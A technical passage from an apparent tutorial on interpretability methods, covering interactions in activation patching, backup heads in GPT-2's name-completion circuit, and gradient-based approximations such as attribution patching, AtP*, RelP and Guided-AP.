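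In studies of people, a path-specific effect can be impossible to recover from experiments because of a *recanting witness*, a variable that lies both on the chosen path and on a route around the mediator. Measuring the effect would require this variable to pass on its treated value along one route and its untreated value along the other. The heart rhythm in the cardiac-arrest study was a recanting witness. The stream entering a transformer layer is also one, but the path-specific effects can still be computed exactly because a program can store both values.

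Networks made of plain layers, each feeding only the next, have no bypass around a whole layer. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, studied networks of this kind that compress a table row or an image into ten numbers and then reconstruct it. They altered a group of features, such as a person's financial details, and measured how far the ten numbers moved. They then repeated this with one layer frozen at its original activations and calculated a mediation ratio:

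(total effect − remaining effect) / total effect.

The ratio was close to 1 for every layer in all 75 trained networks. As the paper acknowledges, this result was almost inevitable, because freezing a whole layer in a chain blocks any effect that would pass through it.

They also use the ratio to check for interaction. They find no values below 0 or above 1 and conclude that the networks behaved linearly enough for the decomposition to hold exactly. However, interaction can be present even when the ratio is from 0 to 1. In the toy network where either activation is enough, freezing *h*₁ leaves the whole effect of 10, so its ratio is 0 and its interaction is −10. In the one where both are needed, freezing *h*₁ removes the effect, so its ratio is 1 and its interaction is 10.

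The diagnostic can also give a false alarm in a network that does have a bypass. If a component lowers the output by 5 and its bypass raises it by 10, the total effect is 5 and the remaining effect is 10. The ratio is −1, even though the two effects add.

### Backup heads and helpers in GPT-2

Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined interactions most closely in the earlier task with sentences about John and Mary, which is usually called *indirect object identification*. The right answer is the name that occurs only once, and the readout is that name's logit minus the other name's.

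They chose this task because Wang and colleagues had already mapped the heads responsible for it in GPT-2 small in 2023, partly by disabling whole groups of them. Nine early heads help detect the repeated name. Four *S-Inhibition heads* use this information to make the *name movers* attend less to John, and the three name movers copy the remaining name to the output. Two *negative name movers* make the right answer less likely. The other eight of the 26 heads are *backup name movers*, which Wang and colleagues noticed because these heads had a direct effect on the answer once the name movers were disabled.

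For the contrast input, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the same sentence with three new names, none repeated. The table shows averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero, and the ranks are out of 144 heads.

| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect (rank) | Interaction | Total indirect effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | −2.281 | +0.294 (12) |
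| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L5H5 | Detects repetition | +0.020 (19) | +1.062 | +1.082 (2) |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | +1.214 (1) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Restoring L9H9 in the contrast run raises the readout more than restoring any other head. But removing its clean output from the clean run lowers the readout by only 0.294, because the rest of the network makes up for most of the loss. The effect of L9H6, a name mover, even changes sign, since both restoring it and removing it favour the right answer. An analyst who only removed clean outputs (noising) would rank L9H6 among the three most harmful heads in the model.

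L8H6 shows the reverse pattern. It has the largest total indirect effect, but restoring it in the contrast run doesn't help, presumably because a signal not to attend to John is of no use to name movers when the sentence is about other people.

Neither ranking recovers the known circuit. The top 26 heads by total indirect effect include all nine that detect repetition, but the four backup heads that most resemble name movers fall from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128. The top 26 by pure indirect effect include only one of the nine detectors. Both rankings also average over very different prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across prompts was larger than its average.

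Vaidyanathan and colleagues then compared the two rankings across tasks and models. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between the rankings was 0.996 when the inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. For name completion, it was 0.919 with the two names swapped but 0.509 with three new names. GPT-2 medium had a correlation of 0.15 with three new names. The lowest correlation, 0.10, came from GPT-2 XL on a task with numbers. In this task, the model should continue a prompt like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32, and the contrast input replaces 32 with 01.

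The size of the interaction depends on how far the activations move and how sharply the readout curves over that range, so the amount of changed text doesn't reliably predict it. The researchers explain the pattern, like the earlier gender-bias results, by the similarity of the prompts, but the prompts about years differ by only two digits.

### Interactions within a group

When a researcher noises several components together, new terms appear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that for any group *C*,

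joint effect of *C* = Σ (total indirect effect of each component) + Σ (cross-interaction of each subset *T*),

where *T* runs over every subset of two or more components. If *Y*(*R*) is the readout after noising the components in *R*, then

cross-interaction of *T* = − Σ (−1)^(|*T*| − |*R*|) *Y*(*R*), summed over all subsets *R* of *T*, including the empty one.

|*T*| is the number of components in *T*. For two components, the formula reduces to the joint effect minus the two single effects. Each total indirect effect in the first sum can in turn be split into a pure indirect effect and an interaction with the bypass.

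Redundancy makes a component's interaction with its bypass negative but the cross-interaction positive. When either of two activations is enough, the joint noising effect is 10 and the single effects are 0, so the cross-interaction is +10. In the chain where *h*₁ feeds *h*₂, the joint effect is 3 and the single effects sum to 5, so the cross-interaction is −2. This chain is entirely linear, so a negative value may reflect double counting alone, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute cross-interactions to nonlinearities that the components share.

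Testing pairs isn't always enough. If any one of three activations can produce an output of 10, noising one or two of them has no effect, but noising all three removes the full 10. Every pair then has a cross-interaction of zero, and the whole effect comes from the cross-interaction of all three. A group of *n* components has 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 cross-interactions, so GPT-2 small's 144 heads have more than 10⁴³.

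The task with years is a real example of redundancy. The readout was the average logit of the correct year endings minus the average logit of the incorrect ones. Replacing the output of one early MLP in GPT-2 small with its average over the contrast prompts lowered the readout by 0.374, and doing this to the next MLP lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 sum of the separate effects, so the cross-interaction was +0.216. Using activations from each prompt pair's own contrast input instead of the average gave a similar value, +0.194. An earlier description of this circuit treated the early MLPs mostly as a chain. A pure chain would give negative cross-interactions, like those between the very first MLP and each of the next three.

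Not all the backup heads compensated when Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the three name movers together. The total indirect effect of backup head L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of L11H2 rose from −0.36 to +0.24. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers hardly responded, although their negative interactions with the rest of the network had suggested redundancy. The effect of L10H7, a negative name mover, rose from −1.25 to +0.27. The network's resilience therefore seems to come partly from a head that stops opposing the right answer, as well as from backup heads taking over.

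The effect of a group can also change sign depending on whether the rest of the network is intact. Noising the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the readout by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Noising the other 118 heads lowered the readout by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already noised.

### Does a head's effect survive a change elsewhere?

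Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the readout. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one head at a time in the clean run may not be enough to determine whether the head would still add 0.5 after a change to an earlier head.

Take an earlier head A and a later head B, and summarise their outputs as two numbers, *a* and *b*, both 0 in the clean run. Suppose B simply copies A. Patching A then moves both numbers together, so *b* = *a*, and patching B leaves *a* at 0. Now compare two hypotheses about the readout:

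*y* = *a* + *b*, and *y* = *a* + *b* + 5*a*(*b* − *a*).

The extra term is zero whenever *a* = 0 or *b* = *a*, so both hypotheses fit every single-head patch. A researcher can distinguish them only by controlling both heads. Setting *a* to 1 while holding *b* at 0 gives 1 under one hypothesis and −4 under the other.

Kadu and colleagues count how many interactions single-site patching can miss in this way. A polynomial of degree three in two variables has 10 coefficients. If the connection is affine, meaning that B's output is a straight-line function of A's, single-site patching supplies only 7 independent constraints and leaves 3 of the 10 dimensions, or 30.0%, undetermined. With five sites there are 56 coefficients and 16 constraints, so 71.4% of the dimensions are undetermined. Patching misses fewer interactions when the connection is curved. If B receives A's output through a normalisation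 step, patching can miss only terms of degree five or higher, and if B receives it through a softmax, patching cannot miss any polynomial term.

These results describe idealised connections, with one number for each site. In 185 recorded runs of GPT-2 small and two larger models, single-site patching could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic hypotheses, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, patching both sites together made the interaction suggested by the connection more than ten times as visible, in mean square.

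Combining noising and denoising does reveal an interaction, because it tests a component against two different backgrounds. However, the result covers everything outside the component at once. To test a particular pair, Kadu and colleagues use four runs and set B's output by hand in each:

(both changed) − (only A changed) − (only B changed) + (neither changed).

The four-run result is zero if changing B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. They tested this on name completion in GPT-2 small, with S-Inhibition heads as A and name movers as B, using 256 combinations of replacement values in each run. In the median run, the root-mean-square departure from zero was 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. The largest departure in a run was typically 17.4%. A cubic model fitted to single-site patches could not replace the extra runs, because its typical error in predicting the four-run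 result was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for assuming no interaction.

On 24 new prompts, the departures were again small, with a median below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effects for each of eight sentence templates. This standard is looser than it sounds, because in the original runs that range was usually about 6.5 times the typical effect. The researchers could not tell whether the interaction was larger than for heads with no known role in the task, because most of those results were too close to rounding error, so they treat the finding as exploratory.

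L9H9 is one of the name movers in this test, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that its interaction (−2.281) almost cancels its pure effect. The two findings are compatible because Kadu and colleagues changed one S-Inhibition head while the model read the clean sentence, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared L9H9's effect between runs on two different sentences, so everything that bypasses L9H9 differed too.

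Setting B's output by hand also blocks the main route by which S-Inhibition heads are thought to act, which is changing what the name movers attend to and therefore what they write. In the chain where *h*₂ = 2*h*₁ and the output is their sum, setting both values by hand gives outputs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the four-run result is 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0. But if *h*₂ is free to recompute, noising it lowers the output by 2 when *h*₁ is clean and by nothing once *h*₁ has fallen to 0. Vaidyanathan and colleagues let later heads recompute, and found that noising the S-Inhibition head L8H6 halved the effect of the negative name mover L10H7, from −1.25 to −0.62. Kadu and colleagues say that they did not test this route.

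### What can an analyst do about it?

The improvement that takes the least compute is to report both indirect effects, which requires one more run per component and reveals how the component interacts with the rest of the model. For L9H6, it would show that the sign of the effect depends on the direction of the patch. However, reporting both effects does not divide the total effect into shares. Averaging them gives each activation 5 out of 10 in both networks with an interaction, but in the chain the averages are 3 and 2, which add up to 5 when the total effect is only 3.

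Another option is to choose more similar inputs, which reduces the interaction but can hide components. In GPT-2 small, the rankings by pure and total indirect effect nearly agree when the two names are swapped instead of replaced. But both sentences then repeat a name, and all four heads of L5H5's type rank outside the top 26 by total indirect effect. L5H5 ranked second when the contrasting sentence had no repeated name.

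Patching groups deals with redundancy and double counting if the analyst knows which components belong together. Patching the two activations in each toy network together gives exactly the total effect. But the right groups are hard to find. GPT-2 small has more than 10,000 pairs of heads, and Wang and colleagues found the backup heads because they already had a hypothesis about what the name movers did. A group score also doesn't show which members produced the effect.

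Interventional effects can be made to sum to the total, but only with the help of a remainder. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, use the decomposition

total effect = direct effect + Σ (effect through each mediator) + residual interaction.

The equation holds no matter how far the sum of the separate effects is from the total effect. In the toy network where either activation alone is enough, the separate effects are 10 and 10, the direct effect is 0, and the residual is −10.

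Rountree and colleagues go further by training a network to have a small residual. Its mediators are vectors for human concepts, such as "climb" and "dive" in a network that controls an aircraft, and the input can affect the output only through them. One penalty compares the change in output when all the concepts switch on together with the sum of the changes when each switches on alone. With this and related penalties, the concepts labelled as present carried 94.5% of the effect on the pitch and roll commands, compared with 88.1% without the penalties, with nearly the same task error. That percentage measures whether the right concepts drive the output, not whether their effects add up. The training also builds a new output stage on top of an existing network, so it doesn't make the original network's components additive.

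Rountree and colleagues calculated those percentages by averaging each effect over every order in which the concepts could change. The resulting averages are Shapley values, which sum to the total because the averaging divides the interaction among the concepts.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prefer to treat the interaction as a finding in its own right, as epidemiologists sometimes do. They cite a study in which drinking alcohol appeared to cause infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger adults but to prevent it in older ones. An average over all ages would have missed this. In a network, they suggest reading the interaction together with the pure indirect effect:

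- A positive pure effect with a negative interaction suggests that other components can compensate.
- A pure effect near zero with a positive interaction suggests a component that works only alongside others.
- A negative pure effect with a positive interaction suggests a harmful component that others partly counteract.

These interpretations fit most of the heads in the name-completion circuit, but the researchers already knew what those heads did. Three of the eight backup heads were exceptions, with interactions that were positive or close to zero. The researchers warn that the signs will be harder to interpret in networks where functions are less neatly divided among components. The signs also depend on which inputs are compared. L5H5's interaction of +1.062 came from comparing sentences with and without a repeated name, and an analyst who had only swapped John and Mary would have had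 little reason to notice the head.

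## Can gradients replace the interventions?

The language model Chinchilla 70B computes 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*\*). Patching them one at a time would take 2.7 billion forward passes for each pair of prompts. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of the readout with respect to each activation.

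### A slope times a change

Let *M*(*a*) be the readout when a component has the activation *a* and the later layers compute as usual. Patching changes the activation to *a* + *δ*. If the readout is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives

*M*(*a* + *δ*) − *M*(*a*) = ∇*M* · *δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* + higher-order terms.

∇*M* is the gradient at *a*, with one slope for each entry of the activation, and *H* is the Hessian at the same point. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. If the activation changes from (2, 5) to (1, 7) and the gradient is (3, −1), the estimate is 3 × (−1) + (−1) × 2 = −5.

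Two forward passes, one on each input, give the change *δ* for every component. A single backward pass gives every gradient, working from the readout towards the input and using the gradients for later activations to calculate those for earlier ones. In the chain from the previous section, *h*₂ = 2*h*₁ and the output is *h*₁ + *h*₂, so the gradient for *h*₂ is 1. Raising *h*₁ by one unit adds 1 to the output directly and 2 through *h*₂, so its gradient is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. Training uses the same procedure, so the software already exists.

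Noising lowers *h*₁ by 1 and *h*₂ by 2, so the estimated drops in output are 3 and 2. These match the exact effects because the chain is linear. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, exact noising takes 146 forward passes per pair of prompts, while the estimates take two forward passes and one backward pass. Approximating noising uses gradients from the clean run and approximating denoising uses gradients from the contrast run, so estimating both indirect effects takes only one more backward pass.

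Neel Nanda described attribution patching by that name in 2023. Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy then applied it to the connections between components in a 2024 paper on finding circuits automatically. The formula is older. Kramár and colleagues cite similar ones from 2016 and 2017, when researchers were deciding which parts of a network they could delete to reduce the computation needed to run it.

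### When the slope misleads

Suppose the output is 100*σ*(*a*), where *σ*(*a*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Patching lowers *a* from 5 to −5. The output falls from 99.3 to 0.7, but its slope at *a* = 5 is only 0.66.

| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Slope at the starting point | −6.6 |
| Slope and curvature at the starting point | −39.4 |
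| Average slope at two points along the way | −70.1 |
| Average slope at five points | −99.1 |
| Average slope at ten points | −98.7 |
| Exact patch | −98.7 |

The methods that average slopes are versions of *integrated gradients*, which uses the identity

*M*(*a* + *δ*) − *M*(*a*) = ∫₀¹ ∇*M*(*a* + *tδ*) · *δ* *dt*.

As the number of points grows, the average converges to the exact effect. But when only one component moves along the path at a time, every point needs its own forward and backward pass. Using ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B takes 10,240 forward and 10,240 backward passes per prompt, whereas exact patching takes about 1,024 forward passes and no backward ones. Moving all the components together would take only ten passes of each kind, but it would divide the total effect among the components instead of measuring the effect of each.

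The readout can also add curvature, for example when it uses an exponential to convert a predicted log price to euros. A linear regression head adds none. In the earlier example of two activations that each double a price, removing one from the clean run lowers the price from 400 to 200. The slope at 400 is 400 × ln 2, or about 277, so attribution patching estimates a drop of 277 instead of 200. The estimate is exact on the logarithmic scale.

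### Correcting for curvature

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) add the second-order term, ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*, to the estimate. They compute *Hδ*, a *Hessian-vector product*, by multiplying the gradient by *δ* and differentiating the result, which takes one more backward pass. This avoids writing out *H*, which would have almost 17 million entries for an activation with 4,096 entries.

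They also use the correction to define a reliability score:

*R* = |½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*| / |∇*M* · *δ*|.

In the sigmoid example, *R* is 32.8/6.6, or about 4.9, a clear warning. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in the language model Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. Calculating the score requires the same Hessian-vector product as a one-step correction, so it saves no computation over making the correction. It is more useful for choosing which components to patch exactly.

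The gradient estimate and its curvature correction can both fail where a network has sharp corners. If the output is ReLU(*a*) and *a* rises from −1 to 5, the output rises by 5. But the slope and curvature at −1 are zero, so the estimate and its correction are too. Zhang and Wang's error bounds assume the network is smooth, which is true of most current language models but not of many smaller regression networks.

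Even on a smooth curve, one correction may be too crude for a large change. Zhang and Wang also divide the patch into *K* equal steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at the start of each. The theoretical bound on the error shrinks as 1/*K*². On the sigmoid, two steps give −136.5 because the second starts where the curve is steepest, but five steps give −99.4.

They tested the method on attention heads, using tasks that required the model to complete names, continue years or recall facts. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

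| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| GPT-2 small, years | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |

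The best result was on years in another model, Gemma-2-2B, where one step cut the error from 7.41% to 0.62%. On names in Pythia-410M, one step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang explain that the patch there is too large for a second-order approximation. On factual recall, five steps cut the error by less than a tenth in three of the five models and by just over a fifth in the other two. The remaining errors, between 32% and 64%, are too large for a useful estimate of how far a component moves the output.

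Zhang and Wang treat integrated gradients as the ceiling for accuracy, since it should converge to the exact effect. But on names in Pythia-410M, its error rose from 17.26% with ten points to 18.47% with 35. Sampling the path more finely should have reduced the error, unless the readout is extremely jagged along the path or the path and the exact patch did not represent quite the same intervention. Until someone resolves this, the other errors in the table are weak evidence about the curvature of these networks.

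The correction can still improve the estimates for individual components. On the name task in GPT-2 small, head L4H11 has the seventh-largest exact effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score, 1.32, had flagged this head.

### Where does the error come from?

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network downstream of a component, not from the component's own nonlinear function. For attention heads, this is true almost by definition, because they patched each head's output, which passes through only a linear map before joining the residual stream.

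Their results for neurons suggest the opposite. A researcher can patch either a neuron's weighted sum or the output of its nonlinear function. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for the sums and 4.3% for the outputs. The downstream network is the same in both cases, so most of the additional error must come from the nonlinear function.

They support the downstream explanation mainly by comparing two curvatures. The readout's curvature with respect to a neuron's sum was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's function alone, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting estimates with the function's curvature alone left errors above 750%. But this local correction, as they define it, omits the slope of the later layers. In the sigmoid example, the output's curvature is 100 times that of *σ* because the next operation multiplies by 100. That operation is linear, so all the error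 comes from the sigmoid. A fair local correction would include the factor of 100.

Kramár and colleagues avoid much of this error by patching neurons after their nonlinear function. An exact patch gives the same result before or after the function, because setting a neuron's sum has the same effect as setting the corresponding output.

The correction is also hard to compute both quickly and accurately. Zhang and Wang describe computing it for all components at once, by multiplying the Hessian by the vector of all their changes. This includes interactions between components that patching a single component would not involve. In the earlier example, where a price is floor area times a district's rate, noising the area alone lowers the price by 300, and attribution patching gets this exactly right. But the contrast input lowers the area by 50 and the rate by 3, so the combined calculation adds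 ½ × (−50) × (−3) = 75 and changes the correct −300 to −225. Avoiding this error takes a separate Hessian-vector product for each component, which removes much of the computational advantage over exact patching.

### Repairing the backward pass

Other researchers calculate the gradients differently. Kramár and colleagues developed AtP\*, which addresses two cases where attribution patching misses important components.

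The first is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query vector with key vectors, then uses a softmax to convert the results to weights that sum to one and determine how much it takes from each token. When only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, the slope is almost zero, as it was at *a* = 5, even though a different key could redirect the head entirely. AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses slopes only for the steps that follow. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

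The second is cancellation. Suppose an activation raises the output by 100 directly and lowers it by 95 through a later layer, for a true effect of 5. If the estimate of the effect through the later layer is 5% too large, the total becomes 100 − 99.75 = 0.25, and the component looks irrelevant. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In this example, blocking the later layer leaves only the direct effect of 100. In a test on Pythia-12B, the three important neurons that this method recovered most clearly had direct effects equal to 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. Cancellation with a direct effect can explain the first two cases but not the third.

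The averaging discards the estimate's sign and, by design, changes its size. An analyst can therefore use AtP\* to find candidates for exact patching, but shouldn't report its scores as effects. Kramár and colleagues evaluated how well it ranked components, not how accurately it estimated their effects.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces slopes with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing an output back through a network. RelP's rules treat attention weights, the scaling factor in layer normalisation, and *g*(*x*) in common activation functions of the form *x* × *g*(*x*) as constants. The coefficient for such an activation function is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the current point on the curve, rather than the slope of the curve at that point.

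One such function, *x* × *σ*(*x*), has its minimum of −0.278 at *x* = −1.278. The slope there is zero, so attribution patching predicts no change for any replacement. RelP's coefficient is *σ*(−1.278) = 0.218, which gives the exact change for a replacement of zero but not in general. Changing *x* to 0 raises the output by 0.278, as RelP predicts. Changing *x* to 2 raises the output by 2.04, but RelP predicts only 0.71.

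On 100 pairs of name-completion prompts, RelP agreed with exact patching better than attribution patching did across eight models, most clearly for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass. However, a high correlation doesn't show that the estimates are the right size, because it would still be perfect if every estimate were ten times too large.

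*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Joakim Edin and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem with a method called GIM. When a head attends less to one token, the softmax redistributes that attention to others. If those tokens carry similar information, the output barely changes and the slope is close to zero. GIM adjusts the softmax slopes to counteract this "attention self-repair". It also holds the scaling in layer normalisation constant and normalises the gradients.

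But self-repair also happens during an exact patch. If another token supplies the missing information, patching one attention score has little effect, and a near-zero estimate is correct. GIM counts a contribution that would matter if the alternatives were missing too. This may help in finding a circuit, but it moves the score away from the single-component effect, which probably explains part of GIM's mixed results in Zhang and Wang's tests. GIM reduced the error across Pythia-410M's heads from 4.4% to 2.6% in a comparison on 20 prompts. For the five most important heads, it did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task.

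### A few exact measurements

An exact patch also shows the error in the gradient estimate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces Guided-AP, which uses these errors to correct the estimates not checked by exact patching.

For a single pair of prompts, they sort the neurons in a layer by estimated effect and sample from across the whole range. They patch the sampled neurons to measure their effects exactly, then add the median error to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. If five sampled estimates are too low by 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50, each of the other estimates rises by 0.03, because the median keeps the one large error from distorting the correction. They then patch the neurons with the largest estimates to measure those effects exactly too.

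In Gemma-2-9B, each layer has 14,336 MLP neurons. The researchers patched 256 of them, including a sample of 64 for the correction. Compared with spending the same running time only on checking the largest estimates, this reduced the average error by 17% for completing names, 20% for subject–verb agreement and 26% for recalling facts. The reductions were 11–24% in a model with 14 billion parameters and 14–18% in one with 32 billion.

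The correction depends on a representative sample. When the researchers instead used the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled for names in Gemma. The correction also mostly improves estimates of small effects. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction adds little for an analyst who only wants to find those neurons.

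Zhang and colleagues also timed the alternatives on Gemma's layers. Guided-AP took 1.3 to 2.7 seconds per layer. A one-step curvature correction for 256 neurons took about 19 seconds, and a four-step correction took about 132. Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task, so it was faster than the four-step correction of 256.

Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. In a second experiment, the researchers measured the effects of some attention heads exactly on 50 pairs of prompts, then used each head's average error to correct its average estimate on 100 new pairs. For factual completion, this cut the error in the average effects by 75% and 79% in two models with seven to eight billion parameters. These percentages are not comparable with the 17–26% for single prompts, because the baseline here is uncorrected attribution patching, not a set of exact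 checks using the same amount of compute. The researchers project that the initial measurements save compute overall only after about 500 to 2,700 prompts.

The same correction made the average effects on the name task 52% less accurate in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers suspect selection bias, because they chose which heads to measure by the size of each head's estimate. A head's error on prompts where its estimate is unusually large may be a poor predictor of its error on other prompts. They found no clear gain from the correction on subject–verb agreement.

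### Learning a ranking

Instead of estimating each effect separately, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a set of scores, one for each component. At every training step, they choose at random how many components to keep. The current scores then determine a weight *α* between 0 and 1 for each component, with the weights adding up to the chosen number. The component's activation becomes

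*α* × (the value it computes) + (1 − *α*) × (its value on the contrast input).

Gradient descent raises the scores of components that help preserve the clean behaviour. Because the number of components kept varies during training, the result is a single ranking in which each smaller group is part of every larger one. On average, the first training step gives a version of integrated gradients in which all the components move together and the middle of the path counts most. Later steps depend on the scores learned so far and test each component in many partly patched networks, so a redundant component can rank high because its backup is missing from some of them.

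The method came first on the leaderboard of a benchmark for finding circuits, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark measures how much of the difference between two answers' logits remains when only a group of the highest-ranked components keep their clean values. Groups that reproduced the full model's difference at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the groups often exaggerate the model's preference, for example by leaving out components that oppose the right answer. In a model that predicts house prices, a group that made the difference between two houses' predicted prices five times too large would explain the prediction poorly.

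Arora and colleagues recognise that the score has no upper limit, and they also measure the accuracy of the answers that small groups give. On this second measure, their method either beat integrated gradients or came close behind. But the method's scores have no units, and adding the same number to all of them leaves the ranking unchanged, so an analyst can't use them to calculate how many euros a component adds to a price.

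### When is exact patching still necessary?

Kramár and colleagues recommend using gradient estimates to shorten the list of candidates, then patching the top ones exactly. This removes components that only looked important, but it misses important ones that the estimates ranked too low. To check for missed components, they patch random groups of the remaining ones and compare the groups that contain a given component with those that don't. This gives an upper bound on the effects they may have missed. The bound relies on effects roughly adding up, so redundant components can make it too low.

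For whole layers or residual streams, exact patching is usually the better choice from the start. There are few of them (GPT-2 small has 12 layers), and replacing one makes a large change whose effect a gradient may estimate poorly. Patching can still take many runs if the prompt is long and the researcher wants a separate result for every token.

Ordinary gradients do not work for some readouts. If the readout is a number parsed from a language model's text, a tiny change in an activation usually leaves the text unchanged, so the slope is zero until the model writes a different digit. The most probable bin of a histogram has the same problem. The analyst can use exact patching or choose a smooth readout, such as the histogram's mean, but a smooth readout measures a different effect.

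Gradients also cannot reveal interactions between components. For components that do not feed one another, the first-order estimate for a group is the sum of the separate estimates. In the network where either *h*₁ or *h*₂ is enough to produce an output of 10, the output's gradient with respect to each is zero on the clean input. Attribution patching therefore predicts that noising both will change nothing, but the output falls from 10 to 0.

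For each activation alone, however, the prediction of zero is exactly right, so even a perfect approximation of noising would rank both activations last. It would also miss whatever the clean and contrast inputs have in common. If a patch creates a combination of activations that no real input produces, the approximation would reproduce the misleading result.

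## How do mediation scores differ from other attribution methods?

Attribution patching approximates activation patching scores with less computation. Several other methods also score components in the units of the output, but they measure different quantities, so their scores can differ from patching scores even when every calculation is correct. One measures what a component adds at the final layer. Others divide the whole change in the output among the components.

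### Reading contributions at the final layer

*Direct linear attribution* relies on the fact that a transformer's final vector is a sum. If *e* is the original input vector and *o*ᵢ is what component *i* adds to the residual stream, then

*h* = *e* + Σᵢ *o*ᵢ,

and a regression head turns this into

*r* = *w* · *h* + *b* = *w* · *e* + Σᵢ *w* · *o*ᵢ + *b*.

The score of component *i* is *w* · *o*ᵢ. In the earlier example, *h* was (4, 1, 3), *w* was (10, 5, −2), *b* was 1 and the output was 40. Suppose the input vector contributed (1, 0, 1) to *h*, an attention head contributed (2, 1, 0) and an MLP contributed (1, 0, 2). Their scores are 8, 25 and 6, and adding *b* to them gives the output, 40.

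To explain why the output differs between two inputs, an analyst subtracts each component's score on the contrast input from its score on the clean input. The constant cancels, and the differences sum to the total effect. This takes one forward pass per input, however many components there are. When the readout is a token's logit in a language model, the same calculation is called direct logit attribution.

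The method leaves out a component's effects through later layers. In the chain where *h*₂ = 2*h*₁ and the output is *h*₁ + *h*₂, it gives *h*₁ a score of 1 and *h*₂ a score of 2, although *h*₂ depends only on *h*₁. Noising gives them scores of 3 and 2, so the two methods rank the activations in opposite orders even though the network is linear and has no redundancy.

Direct linear attribution amounts to patching only the path from a component straight to the final layer, while every other component keeps its stored output. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) call the result the component's direct effect, and call the result of an ordinary ablation its total effect. In mediation analysis, these terms describe effects of the input rather than the component. When the replacement value comes from a contrast input, the component's total effect in their sense is the input's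 indirect effect through that component.

One study compared the effect of ablating a layer with the loss of that layer's direct contribution to the output. It used a language model with seven billion parameters and 1,209 prompts about facts, ablating one layer's attention or MLP at a time. Ablation should do at least as much damage as the loss of the direct contribution, since it can also disrupt later layers, but for most prompts and layers it did less. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution, and late MLPs that normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the loss. The two measures agreed well only in the late layers, where few layers remain to compensate.

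The network where either of two activations is enough works in the same way. Its output is 10*h*₁ + 10*h*₂ − 10*m*, where *m* = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1). On the clean input, direct linear attribution gives *h*₁, *h*₂ and *m* scores of 10, 10 and −10. Noising *h*₁ removes its 10 but also lowers *m* from 1 to 0, which removes the −10, so the output stays the same.

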